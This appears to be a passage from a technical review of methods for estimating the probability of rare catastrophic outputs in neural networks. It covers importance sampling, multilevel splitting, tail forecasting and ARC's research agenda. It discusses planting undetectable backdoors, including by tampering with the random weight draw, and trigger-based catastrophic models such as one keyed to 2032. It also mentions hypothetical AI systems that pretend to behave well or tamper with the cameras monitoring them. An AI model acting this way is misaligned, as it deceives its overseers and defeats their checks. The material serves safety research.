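### Searching for inputs that produce the token

The other two methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution Q, under which the target token is more common, and correct for the change by weighting each success:

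Pr over x from D of [M(x) = t] = mean over x from Q of [D(x)/Q(x) if M(x) = t, and 0 otherwise].

Suppose a model emits the target only if three particular tokens appear in three particular positions, each with probability 0.001, so the true probability is 10^-9. If Q gives each of those tokens a probability of one half, one sample in eight succeeds, and each success has weight (0.001/0.5)^3, or 8 × 10^-9, so the average is again 10^-9. The estimate is right on average for any Q that can produce every input that makes the model emit the target, but a poor choice of Q makes it extremely variable.

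Independent token gradient importance sampling builds Q one position at a time. It uses the gradient of the target's logit to give each possible token in each position a score, which estimates how much that token would raise the logit. It multiplies each token's original probability by exp(score/T), where T is a tuning constant, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then samples a batch of 256 inputs from the new distribution, updates the scores and repeats, for 256 batches in total.

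Because this Q still treats the positions as independent, it can miss combinations. A model might favour the target only when its last two input tokens are the same, for example. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling instead uses a distribution over whole inputs, proportional to

D(x) exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the target's logit. No simple formula generates samples from this distribution, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that gives the walk the right long-run distribution. It discards the early steps and averages the weighted successes from the rest.

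### Search beats extrapolation

Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by their squared error in log-probability. The table shows those results as the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong, after the fitted correction.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian fit | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
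| Independent token gradient | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Both importance-sampling methods outperformed both extrapolation methods on average, and the ordering is the same under the Itakura–Saito loss. The method that treats positions as independent worked best on the one-layer model, and the random walk worked best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. Results vary widely between individual distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk was far better than quadratic logit decomposition on the "A for American" lists, but worse on Spanish words.

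ARC designed quadratic logit decomposition to estimate the probability of rare events in a trained model without finding an example, but it ranked below methods that search for examples. David Matolcsi, whom Wu and Hilton thank for theoretical contributions, interprets this as a negative result for ARC's programme.

Wu and Hilton accept that importance sampling performed better than extrapolation, but they still prefer extrapolation as a research direction. Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, searching for an input that produces a particular output is hopeless, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. They also point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, the existing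 method of finding bad inputs and training on them, whereas extrapolation could offer something new. They call quadratic logit decomposition, an extrapolation method, an early proof of concept, and their case for it rests on such theoretical examples rather than its measured accuracy.

All the estimates cover short inputs of independently drawn tokens. The "English" inputs consist of English words, but hardly any are sentences. The test does not cover natural prompts, answers longer than one token, or randomly sampled outputs.

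### Scoring without the fitted correction

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) reuses the same benchmark and criticises the correction ax^c + b. Fitting the correction requires the true probabilities, which a developer studying a rare failure would not have. The correction also turns an estimate of zero into a plausible small number, which hides a practical problem.

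The paper's replacement loss stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α-2) × (the integral of (s - p)/(s + ε)^α from s = p to s = q).

The constant α determines how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. At α = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates of the same size give about the same loss, roughly 3 for a tenfold error and 16 for a hundredfold error. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. Wu and Hilton used this loss with α = 2 and ε = 0.

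The paper also introduces a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. If 40% of samples pass a first threshold, 40% of those pass a second, and so on, the chance of passing 23 thresholds in a row is 0.4^23, or about 7 × 10^-10. Here the thresholds are values of the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and the last threshold is zero:

1. Fit a distribution to whitened activations from 65,536 random inputs. The paper uses independent Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian.
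2. Start with 2,000 recorded activations and set the next threshold so that about 40% of them pass.
3. Discard the rest and fill the gaps with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every copy at random for 900 steps, following the fitted distribution and rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed.

Without the fitted correction, the ranking reverses. The table shows average losses at α = 1.5.

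| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Independent token gradient | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, and so returned zero. The penalty for a zero estimate depends on ε. With the value used here, it is about 30 when the true probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 when it is 10^-5. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the choice of scoring, although a developer who gets an estimate of zero has learned very little. In the paper, fixing a bug in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition improved that method's results.

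Even the best losses are large. An estimate wrong by a factor of about 110 would have a loss of 17, though the reported loss is an average, which a few very bad estimates can dominate. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Multilevel splitting is less biased, but its errors vary more from token to token. At α = 2, which penalizes overestimates only lightly, quadratic logit decomposition becomes the better method. A developer worried about missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it, and it also takes only about 1/300 to 1/400 of the computing time.

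The true probabilities are uncertain too. For an output with probability 10^-9, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four occurrences, so the measured probability has a relative error of about 48%. In the paper, removing the targets with the fewest occurrences meant that multilevel splitting was no longer consistently ahead at α = 1.5, though it still led when the scoring gave extra weight to the rarest remaining targets.

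The paper also varied the tails of the fitted distribution for 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal inputs. With Gaussian tails, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% for the default Student-t distribution and none for even heavier tails. The choice of tail made little difference on two other input distributions, so no single tail shape is right for all of them.

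Multilevel splitting covers the same inputs as Wu and Hilton's tests. It has the further limitation that some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any sequence of tokens, because it estimates a probability over activations drawn from the fitted distribution.

### Rare samples from a fixed prompt

Other studies fix both the weights and the prompt, so only the sampled output is random. They estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour.

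Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole answers, which they draw from an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour more often. A judge model flags answers, and they weight each flagged answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. To keep the weights manageable, they mix the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after some number of tokens. They choose these settings using a subset of the prompts.

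The method estimates probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 samples. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would miss an event that rare about 95% of the time. Overall, the method's estimates match those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

However, this check cannot confirm the method's much smaller probability estimates, including one of 5 × 10^-12. The reference values come from 10,000 plain samples for each prompt, and Angell and colleagues leave out prompts where those samples showed no event, so the lowest possible reference value is 10^-4, or one occurrence. Errors by the judge model affect both the estimates and the reference values, so agreement between the two does not reveal those errors.

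Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 prompts in 25 ways, without trying to provoke failures, the estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. One estimate rose from about 10^-7 to 0.28.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, published in September, reach much rarer events, with reference probabilities that they estimated independently. They too use importance sampling from an altered model, but they obtain it by adjusting the original model's weights through training. Their analysis shows what a good altered model needs. Let μ be the true probability, N the number of samples, and r the share of the altered model's outputs that show the event. The variance of the estimate is

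(μ^2/N) × ((1 - r)/r + χ^2/r),

where χ^2 measures how unevenly the altered model raises the probabilities of the different outputs that count as the event. If r is one half and χ^2 is zero, 128 samples give a typical relative error of 9%. If χ^2 is 100, the error rises to 125%, even though half the samples still show the event.

Their training objective therefore has two terms. The first rewards a smooth score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, so it guides training before the event appears in any sample. The second penalises departures from the original model, and training adjusts the penalty's strength when the weights become too uneven.

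Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events below 10^-7 averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Estimates this accurate can usually distinguish 10^-7 from 10^-9, but they can't reliably distinguish 10^-7 from 10^-8.

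Importance sampling can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose a model can reach the event by two equally likely routes, and the altered model almost never takes one of them. Nearly every run will then give about half the true probability, so comparing runs won't reveal the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure from the observed weights that they haven't missed a route. Each of their estimates, like those of Angell and colleagues, also applies only to a single fixed prompt.

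### Forecasting from a few queries to many

Jones and colleagues let both the query and the output vary. They aim to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many future queries from the elicitation probabilities in a much smaller evaluation set.

Let S(τ) be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above τ. Among n random queries, the highest elicitation probability is typically near the value of τ for which S(τ) = 1/n. With a thousand queries, a developer can estimate S down to about one in a thousand. Estimating smaller values of S requires an assumption about the tail.

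Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into the score -ln(-ln p), which spreads out values of p near zero. They assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, many common distributions, including the Gaussian, have tails that are nearly straight in this sense over a limited range. The line is wrong for distributions with heavier tails or a fixed upper limit.

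In terms of τ, the assumption is that

S(τ) = C × (ln(1/τ))^k

for some constants C and k. Setting this equal to 1/n shows that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of 1/τ by the same factor. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10^-9 among 100 queries and 10^-6 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, or by a third. The forecast for 10,000 queries is then 10^-4, for 100,000 about 0.2%, and for a million about 1.7%.

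Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast the emergence of several undesirable behaviours for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had evaluated. Angell and colleagues note that estimating each elicitation probability by sampling would have taken too much compute, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one handwritten target answer as a proxy. One weakness of the forecasts is that this proxy can be much smaller than the probability of the behaviour, because the model might show the behaviour in many other words.

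Angell and colleagues replaced the proxy with their own estimates and tested a related forecast. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is 1 - F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rephrased prompts and closely predicted the results for the other 70%. This was an easier test, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also split the prompts at random, so almost every original prompt had rephrasings in both sets.

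These forecasts apply to new queries drawn independently from the same distribution as the evaluation set. They do not cover users who search for failures, unless the evaluation set represents their queries too. Even without such users, a small group of unusual queries can make the straight-line forecast wrong. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model misbehave half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries will miss that phrase 99.9% of the time, and the line fitted to the other queries might forecast a highest elicitation probability of 1.7% among a million queries. But a million new queries have a 63% chance of including the phrase at least once, in which case the highest elicitation probability is at least 50%.

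## Why do these arguments fail for trained networks?

The concentration bounds for random networks assume randomly drawn weights, but training fits a network's weights to data. Estimates that start from a trained network's actual weights avoid this problem, but they depend on other assumptions that trained networks often violate.

### Training makes the weights depend on the inputs

In the bounds for random networks, the input is fixed before the weights are drawn at random. In training, the inputs come first and every adjustment to the weights depends on them, so the weights are no longer independent of those inputs or of one another.

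The bound can fail after training changes only a small fraction of the weights. Take the single neuron with 10,000 weights of +1 or -1, and a training input x whose coordinates are also +1 or -1. Before training, about half of the weights match the sign of the corresponding coordinate, so the output on x is close to zero relative to its standard deviation of 100. If training flips 600 of the weights that do not match, the output rises to about 5,600 - 4,400 = 1,200, which is 12 standard deviations above zero. A random neuron has a probability of about 10^-33 of producing an output this large on x.

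The other 94% of the weights are unchanged. On an unrelated input, the flips typically move the output by only half a standard deviation, so someone who tested the neuron on such inputs would notice nothing odd.

A bound for random weights can still limit what training does if training is not too selective. As before, b bits of selection can multiply the probability of any event by at most 2^b. This neuron has 2^10,000 possible weight settings, so b is at most 10,000. At that maximum, the Gaussian bound multiplied by 2^10,000 falls below 1 only beyond 118 standard deviations. The neuron's output can never exceed 100 standard deviations, so the bound does not rule out any possible output.

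A better repair is to change the reference distribution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests treating an unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other distribution. For the neuron, we could use a distribution in which each weight matches x with probability 56%. The output on x then has mean 1,200 and standard deviation 99, so the observed value is unsurprising. Defining this distribution requires specifying x, which takes 10,000 bits for an arbitrary input but only 20 bits if x is in a known list of a million training inputs. An estimator that has information about the training can therefore correct the error using few additional bits.

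In a trained model, the selection may be harder to see. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain 3-CNF formula, which is a list of conditions, called clauses, on true-or-false variables. If each clause involves three different variables, it rules out one of their eight settings, so a random input satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of the chance that a random input satisfies the whole formula, and this estimate is exactly right on average over randomly chosen formulas.

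With 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the product is about 10^-58, and a random formula almost certainly has no solution. But if someone first picks a setting of the variables and then includes only clauses it satisfies, the formula has at least one solution. The model's failure rate on uniformly random inputs is then at least 2^-100, about 10^28 times the estimate.

ARC also shows how visible structure can improve such estimates. Suppose a formula has 100 clauses, and setting one variable to true satisfies 20 of them. Assuming the clauses are independent gives an estimated failure rate of 1.6 × 10^-6. Considering the variable's two values separately, and assuming independence only within each case, raises the estimate to 1.1 × 10^-5.

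### One trigger can set off many rare events

From here on, the weights are fixed and the input is random, unless stated otherwise. Estimates of the failure rate often rely on multiplying probabilities. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe detector flags an action only if the action is too large in 20 specific directions at once. If each direction depends on a feature (a pattern of activity inside the network) that is active on one input in 100, and the features are independent, the failure rate is (1/100)^20 = 10^-40.

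Now add a trigger that is present on one input in 10^12 and switches on all 20 features. On all other inputs, the features are independent as before. The failure rate becomes

10^-12 + (1 - 10^-12) × 10^-40 ≈ 10^-12,

which is 10^28 times the original estimate. The table shows how little of this change is visible in small groups of features.

| Particular features active together | Probability if independent | Probability with the trigger |
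|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | higher by one part in 10^10 |
| 2 | 10^-4 | higher by one part in 10^8 |
| 6 | 10^-12 | 2 × 10^-12 |
| 7 | 10^-14 | 10^-12 |
| 20 | 10^-40 | 10^-12 |

Correcting the estimate for all 190 pairs of features would change 10^-40 by only about two parts in a million. The excess becomes large only in groups of about seven features, and a layer of 256 neurons has more than 10^16 ordered groups of seven. Measuring the correlations doesn't help either, because the correlation between two features is about 10^-10. Detecting it by sampling would take around 10^20 inputs, compared with about 10^12 to see the trigger itself.

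Even if we knew the exact probability of each feature being active and of each pair being active together, the failure rate could still be anything up to about 10^-4, since all 20 features cannot be active together more often than any two of them are.

Hilton imagines that the model that changes its behaviour in 2032 has one neuron that checks the president's name and two that check other details, and that it acts catastrophically when all three fire. During testing, each neuron might occasionally fire on its own. When 2032 arrives, the date makes all three fire on almost every input, so a trigger that was nearly absent from the tests becomes normal.

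Hilton hopes that an algorithm could find this combination in the weights without anyone having to write a convincing document from 2032. The developer could then train the model to remove it. Even an estimate that was far too low could help with this if it pointed to the right combination. Better estimators could fix this failure when the common cause is visible in the network.

Sometimes the common cause lies outside the network. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes a model that behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts and the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10^-12. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If 1 in 100 extremely unkind prompts also has the other two properties, the probability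 is 2 × 10^-6, which is 250,000 times as high.

Any analysis of the weights may miss a correlation in what people write. Matolcsi reports that ARC accepts this and wants only to account for correlations that the model's weights encode. He considers that reasonable, but doubts that such estimates would help much in predicting how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur.

### Fitted tails miss rare kinds of input

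Some methods fit a distribution to a network's activations instead of multiplying many probabilities. Hilton recalls that his team fitted a Gaussian to language-model logits, but it did not capture their tails.

These arguments can fail when a model responds differently to a rare kind of input. Suppose an activation follows a standard Gaussian on 99.9% of inputs but has a standard deviation of 10 on the other 0.1%, perhaps because they contain computer code. A Gaussian fitted to the activation's values on all inputs has a standard deviation of 1.05.

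| Distance above the mean, in fitted standard deviations | Fitted Gaussian | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10^-10 | 2.6 × 10^-4 |
| 12 | 1.8 × 10^-33 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |

The fit looks excellent at three standard deviations, but at six it underestimates the tail probability by a factor of about 270,000, because almost all values that large come from the rare kind of input.

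The rare inputs also create dependence between uncorrelated activations. Suppose a second activation has the same distribution and becomes more variable on the same inputs, but its sign is unrelated to the sign of the first. The two activations are uncorrelated, but the probability that both are at least six fitted standard deviations above the mean is about 1,000 times the product of their separate probabilities. Methods that remove correlation and then assume independence, such as quadratic logit decomposition, can therefore underestimate this joint probability.

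Fitting a distribution with heavier tails can help, but in the tests of multilevel splitting, no single tail shape suited every input distribution. A fit also can't reveal a kind of input missing from the sample.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a more flexible model, which represents a layer's activations as a sum of many features with independent strengths. The features of each layer come from those of the layer before, so the method can represent a rare input without sampling it. It is difficult to choose a measure of how well the model fits. ARC uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average over inputs of how far the model's log-probabilities are from the true ones.

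An average gives rare inputs very little weight. If a feature matters on one input in 10^12, and leaving it out makes the result 100 bits worse on each of those inputs, the average gets only 10^-10 bits worse. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which could carry a lot of information about catastrophes but almost none about typical inputs. ARC lists finding a measure that is more sensitive to catastrophic behaviour as a major open question.

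### Errors from modelling one layer at a time

ARC also thinks its general framework of modelling one layer after another is fundamentally flawed, and gives an example by Thomas Read. Let h be a fixed function that returns a random-looking 0 or 1. A network's first layer passes on the input x and h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1.

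A layer-by-layer estimator can't use this. After the first layer, it records that the extra value equals 1 with probability 1/2, but h is too complicated for it to record how that value depends on x. At the second layer, it treats the two values as independent and estimates that they agree half of the time. If a network makes 40 comparisons of this kind, each with a different function, and fails only when all 40 succeed, the estimated failure rate is about 10^-12, but the true rate is 1.

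An estimator could avoid the mistake by detecting that both layers do the same calculation, and ARC concludes that this would require modelling all the layers together. That creates another difficulty, which ARC credits to Eric Neyman. Suppose a network checks whether some input could have produced its activations, and fails if none could. The check always passes, because a real network's activations always come from an actual input. But a probability model that allows activations that no input could produce will predict some failures, perhaps many.

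A probability model that allows only consistent activations has the opposite problem. It corresponds to some distribution over actual inputs, so it can give a positive failure rate only if the network fails on at least one of those inputs. For ARC's hard-to-distinguish functions, half of which fail on exactly one of N inputs, its estimate would generally have to be zero instead of the sensible 1/(2N).

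ARC suggests that an estimator could keep a list of summary statistics, such as means and covariances, instead of representing a full distribution. No actual distribution would need to have exactly those values. Cumulant propagation already works with such statistics, though it still goes through the network one layer at a time. Both flaws come from a particular way of estimating, so a better method might remove them.

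### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Other failures come from limits on computation. The Alignment Research Center notes that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard. For example, the model that fails on solutions to a 3-CNF formula has a failure rate above zero on uniformly random inputs exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast and sufficiently accurate estimator could therefore be used to determine quickly whether any such formula has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for this exists.

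NP-hardness concerns the hardest formulas, and a trained network might be easier to analyse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone can deliberately produce one that is hard to analyse. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change a network's answer by slightly altering its input. In the paper's example, a bank pays a contractor to train a network that decides on loans, and the contractor can later get any application approved by changing a few details.

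Their first result applies to any classifier. It relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. The failure rate is too small to measure, but someone with the key can find a failure close to any input. Random testing therefore fails, and so does importance sampling, because it has to find inputs that cause the behaviour. Someone who reads the weights still can't feasibly find such an input, although they might notice that the network has an extra component.

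Their other main result is a way to hide the backdoor's existence from a reader who has all the weights and the training data. It covers much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. For networks with a cosine activation function, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much post-quantum cryptography relies on similar assumptions. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes it is hard to find a fully connected group of points planted in a large random graph.

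For these networks, the malicious trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draw. The resulting weights are not independent Gaussians, but no efficient test can distinguish them from independent Gaussians. The concentration bounds for random networks therefore depend on an assumption that nobody can feasibly check from the weights.

Hidden backdoors also limit guarantees for all inputs. Suppose a training method always produced networks without adversarial examples, and a fast checker certified networks as safe without ever making a mistake. The checker would have to reject every backdoored network. If the training method allowed fully hidden backdoors, no fast procedure could distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, so the checker would also have to reject almost all of the honest ones. It could avoid this only by using information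 besides the finished network and its training data, such as proof that the random draw was honest.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove that fully hidden backdoors can exist in networks whose layers were all trained by ordinary gradient-based methods. They describe that part of their work as a proof of concept. Their results also concern a trainer who deliberately hides something, and do not show that ordinary training produces such structure by itself.

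A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it by averaging the network's answers over noisy copies of the input, much as in randomised smoothing. This removes the effect of any alteration far smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger alteration.

### Spotting the trigger when it arrives

Finding a hidden failure in advance may be harder than recognising it when it happens. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the second task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The random quantity is the input that serves as the trigger, while the attacker chooses the functions:

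1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from that distribution decides the trigger.
3. The attacker picks another function from the class, which must disagree with f on the trigger and may disagree with it on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

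With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small enough. How small depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can give every possible pattern of answers. The defender draws a sample of inputs and uses the function's answers on them to predict what a normal function in the class would answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual answer.

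Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, so it probably contains none on which the two functions disagree. The proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15Vε, where V is the VC dimension. Networks with 1.6 × 10^13 bits of parameters have a VC dimension of at most 1.6 × 10^13, so the defender wins at least 99% of the time if ε is below about 4 × 10^-17. Rarity makes a failure harder to find by testing, but it helps this defender because a function with such a small exception is unusual for its class.

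The method is far too slow to use, because each sample in that example would contain at least 5 × 10^15 inputs and the prediction step takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for every class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, they prove that no fast defence does noticeably better than tossing a coin, even when the attacker changes the answer on only one input.

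Besides one-way functions, that proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one the rewritten code came from. Cryptographers published a construction based on well-studied assumptions in 2021.

A program's behaviour can have a reason that an observer is unable to see. Suppose two programs behave identically and never produce a certain output, one because of a simple rule and the other for a much more complicated reason. Their rewritten versions look alike to any efficient observer. The no-coincidence principle could be true of both programs and still not help anyone who has only the rewritten code.

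For simpler classes of models, such as decision trees, looking at the structure can be very effective. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer at the end of a branch. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits and each tree has at most 1,000 branches. A random input follows a particular branch with k tests to its end with probability 2^-k, so the chance that it goes through 30 or more tests is at most 1,000 × 2^-30, or about one in a million.

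If the attacker may change at most a 2^-60 share of the answers, the trigger must go through at least 30 questions in either the original tree or the altered one. Otherwise, the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn, so the trigger is very unlikely to follow a path that long in the original tree. The defender can therefore run the tree once and raise the alarm if the path has 30 or more questions. Christiano and colleagues prove that a test of this kind works for all decision trees of polynomial size. It needs no examples, so it is much faster than learning the function. It is unknown whether anything similar is possible for a class closer to neural networks.

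### Recording structure as it forms

The Alignment Research Center expects that analysing a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate its weights. This is one reason it plans to record structure during training. Whenever the model learned something, such as a chemical fact or a rule of thumb about Go, the same information would be added to the record. If the model later used a scientific fact unknown to humans in a harmful plan, an estimator with the record could take that fact into account.

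The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests starting from an estimate that treats the network as random and updating it at every training step. ARC argues that this might be computationally feasible because training is itself efficient and has all the information about how the weights were selected. The estimate would not have to be accurate for every possible network, but ARC hopes it would be good enough to detect when a model deliberately causes harm.

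The results on backdoors show that the record would have to cover the random draw itself. In the fully hidden backdoors, every step after the draw is carried out honestly, so a faithful record of those steps would reveal nothing unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together, so that no single dishonest party controls them. Matolcsi points out that a company might only make further adjustments to a model it first trained years earlier, in which case the early part of the record would be missing. He believes that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

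A complete record may still not give a useful estimate. Matolcsi recalls an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. If developers fill in random primes of the right size, the probability of including a correct one is of the order of 10^-305. Even a perfect estimate would be so small that training the model to lower it would have practically no effect.

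Hilton points out that a distribution can be defined by a condition even if nobody can produce an input that meets it. For instance, an estimator might be able to work with all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Similarly, a developer could ask how the model behaves on inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. This would remove the factor of 10^-305, but the developer would first have to suspect that the condition matters. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but he knows of no proposed solution.

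### Which facts need an explanation?

Matolcsi's objections also apply to networks that nobody has tried to obfuscate. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his three posts to readers who want to understand the difficulties. His main worry is what he calls empirical regularities. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. When we explain a network's behaviour, we have to take some facts like this as given. But if we can also take "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as given, the explanation offers no protection against a model that is only pretending.

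ARC planned to let an automatic search decide which facts to explain, using a limited amount of computation. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define the right goal for such a search. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its computation to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and never reach any deceptive behaviour. Without that reward, the search might never look for the causes of the model's good behaviour.

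He sees a similar problem when a model relies on things outside itself. Explaining its success may involve how a Python interpreter works, what is on the internet, or how other agents behave. For example, we expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Similarly, we might say an AI system succeeds because it is competent and wants to succeed, but this would be equally true of a system that did the task honestly and one that tampered with the cameras monitoring it.

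Matolcsi also doubts that every mathematical fact has a short explanation. Mathematicians widely believe the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and -1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument that it should be true and found none. Their principle therefore implies that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that nobody has discovered.

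One of his former colleagues replied that no realistic application to AI safety could avoid the question of empirical regularities. In 2026, ARC's side gave a bolder answer, saying that ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept facts without explanation only when they describe the data. ARC no longer plans to choose which details of a network deserve an explanation. A single explanation, about as long as the network's weights, should capture all the structure that training produced. The estimator would handle the remaining unstructured details by using more computing time.

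On this view, a preference for simple facts distinguishes "Obama" from good behaviour. The fact that one name follows another can be stated very briefly. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, because it covers everything the model does. That claim should therefore follow from many simpler facts about the data, together with the calculations in the weights. ARC concedes that it still has to decide which facts about the data to include, and it has not tested the approach on a real model.

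The Alignment Research Center accepts that facts about the data have to come from samples, since no analysis of a network can reveal how often people ask for help with homework. It considers sampling safer for data than for models, because training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers, while the world has mostly not been shaped that way, though deliberately corrupted training data would be an exception.

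A simple case shows what this division of labour could achieve. Suppose the input is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and the network fails when the number is more than 5 above some reference level. If the true mean is at that level, the failure rate is 2.9 × 10^-7, and 10,000 samples will almost certainly include no failure. But we can estimate the mean from those samples to within about 0.01, and use it to calculate the failure rate to within about 5%. This works only because we assumed that the input is Gaussian. Nobody has an equally simple description of the text that people send to a language model, and an error in the assumed tail could again change the answer by many orders of magnitude.

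Matolcsi is not convinced that low probability estimation can work at the scale ARC needs. For example, a chatbot given ten random words might write a reply of at least 100 words that ends with a threat to kill the user. This could happen in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how a method could add up their probabilities. ARC usually responds that it only needs to match the model's own information about such probabilities. Matolcsi says that in more than a year at ARC he never understood what that meant. He puts the probability that ARC's full plan succeeds at roughly zero.

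*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, splits the plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
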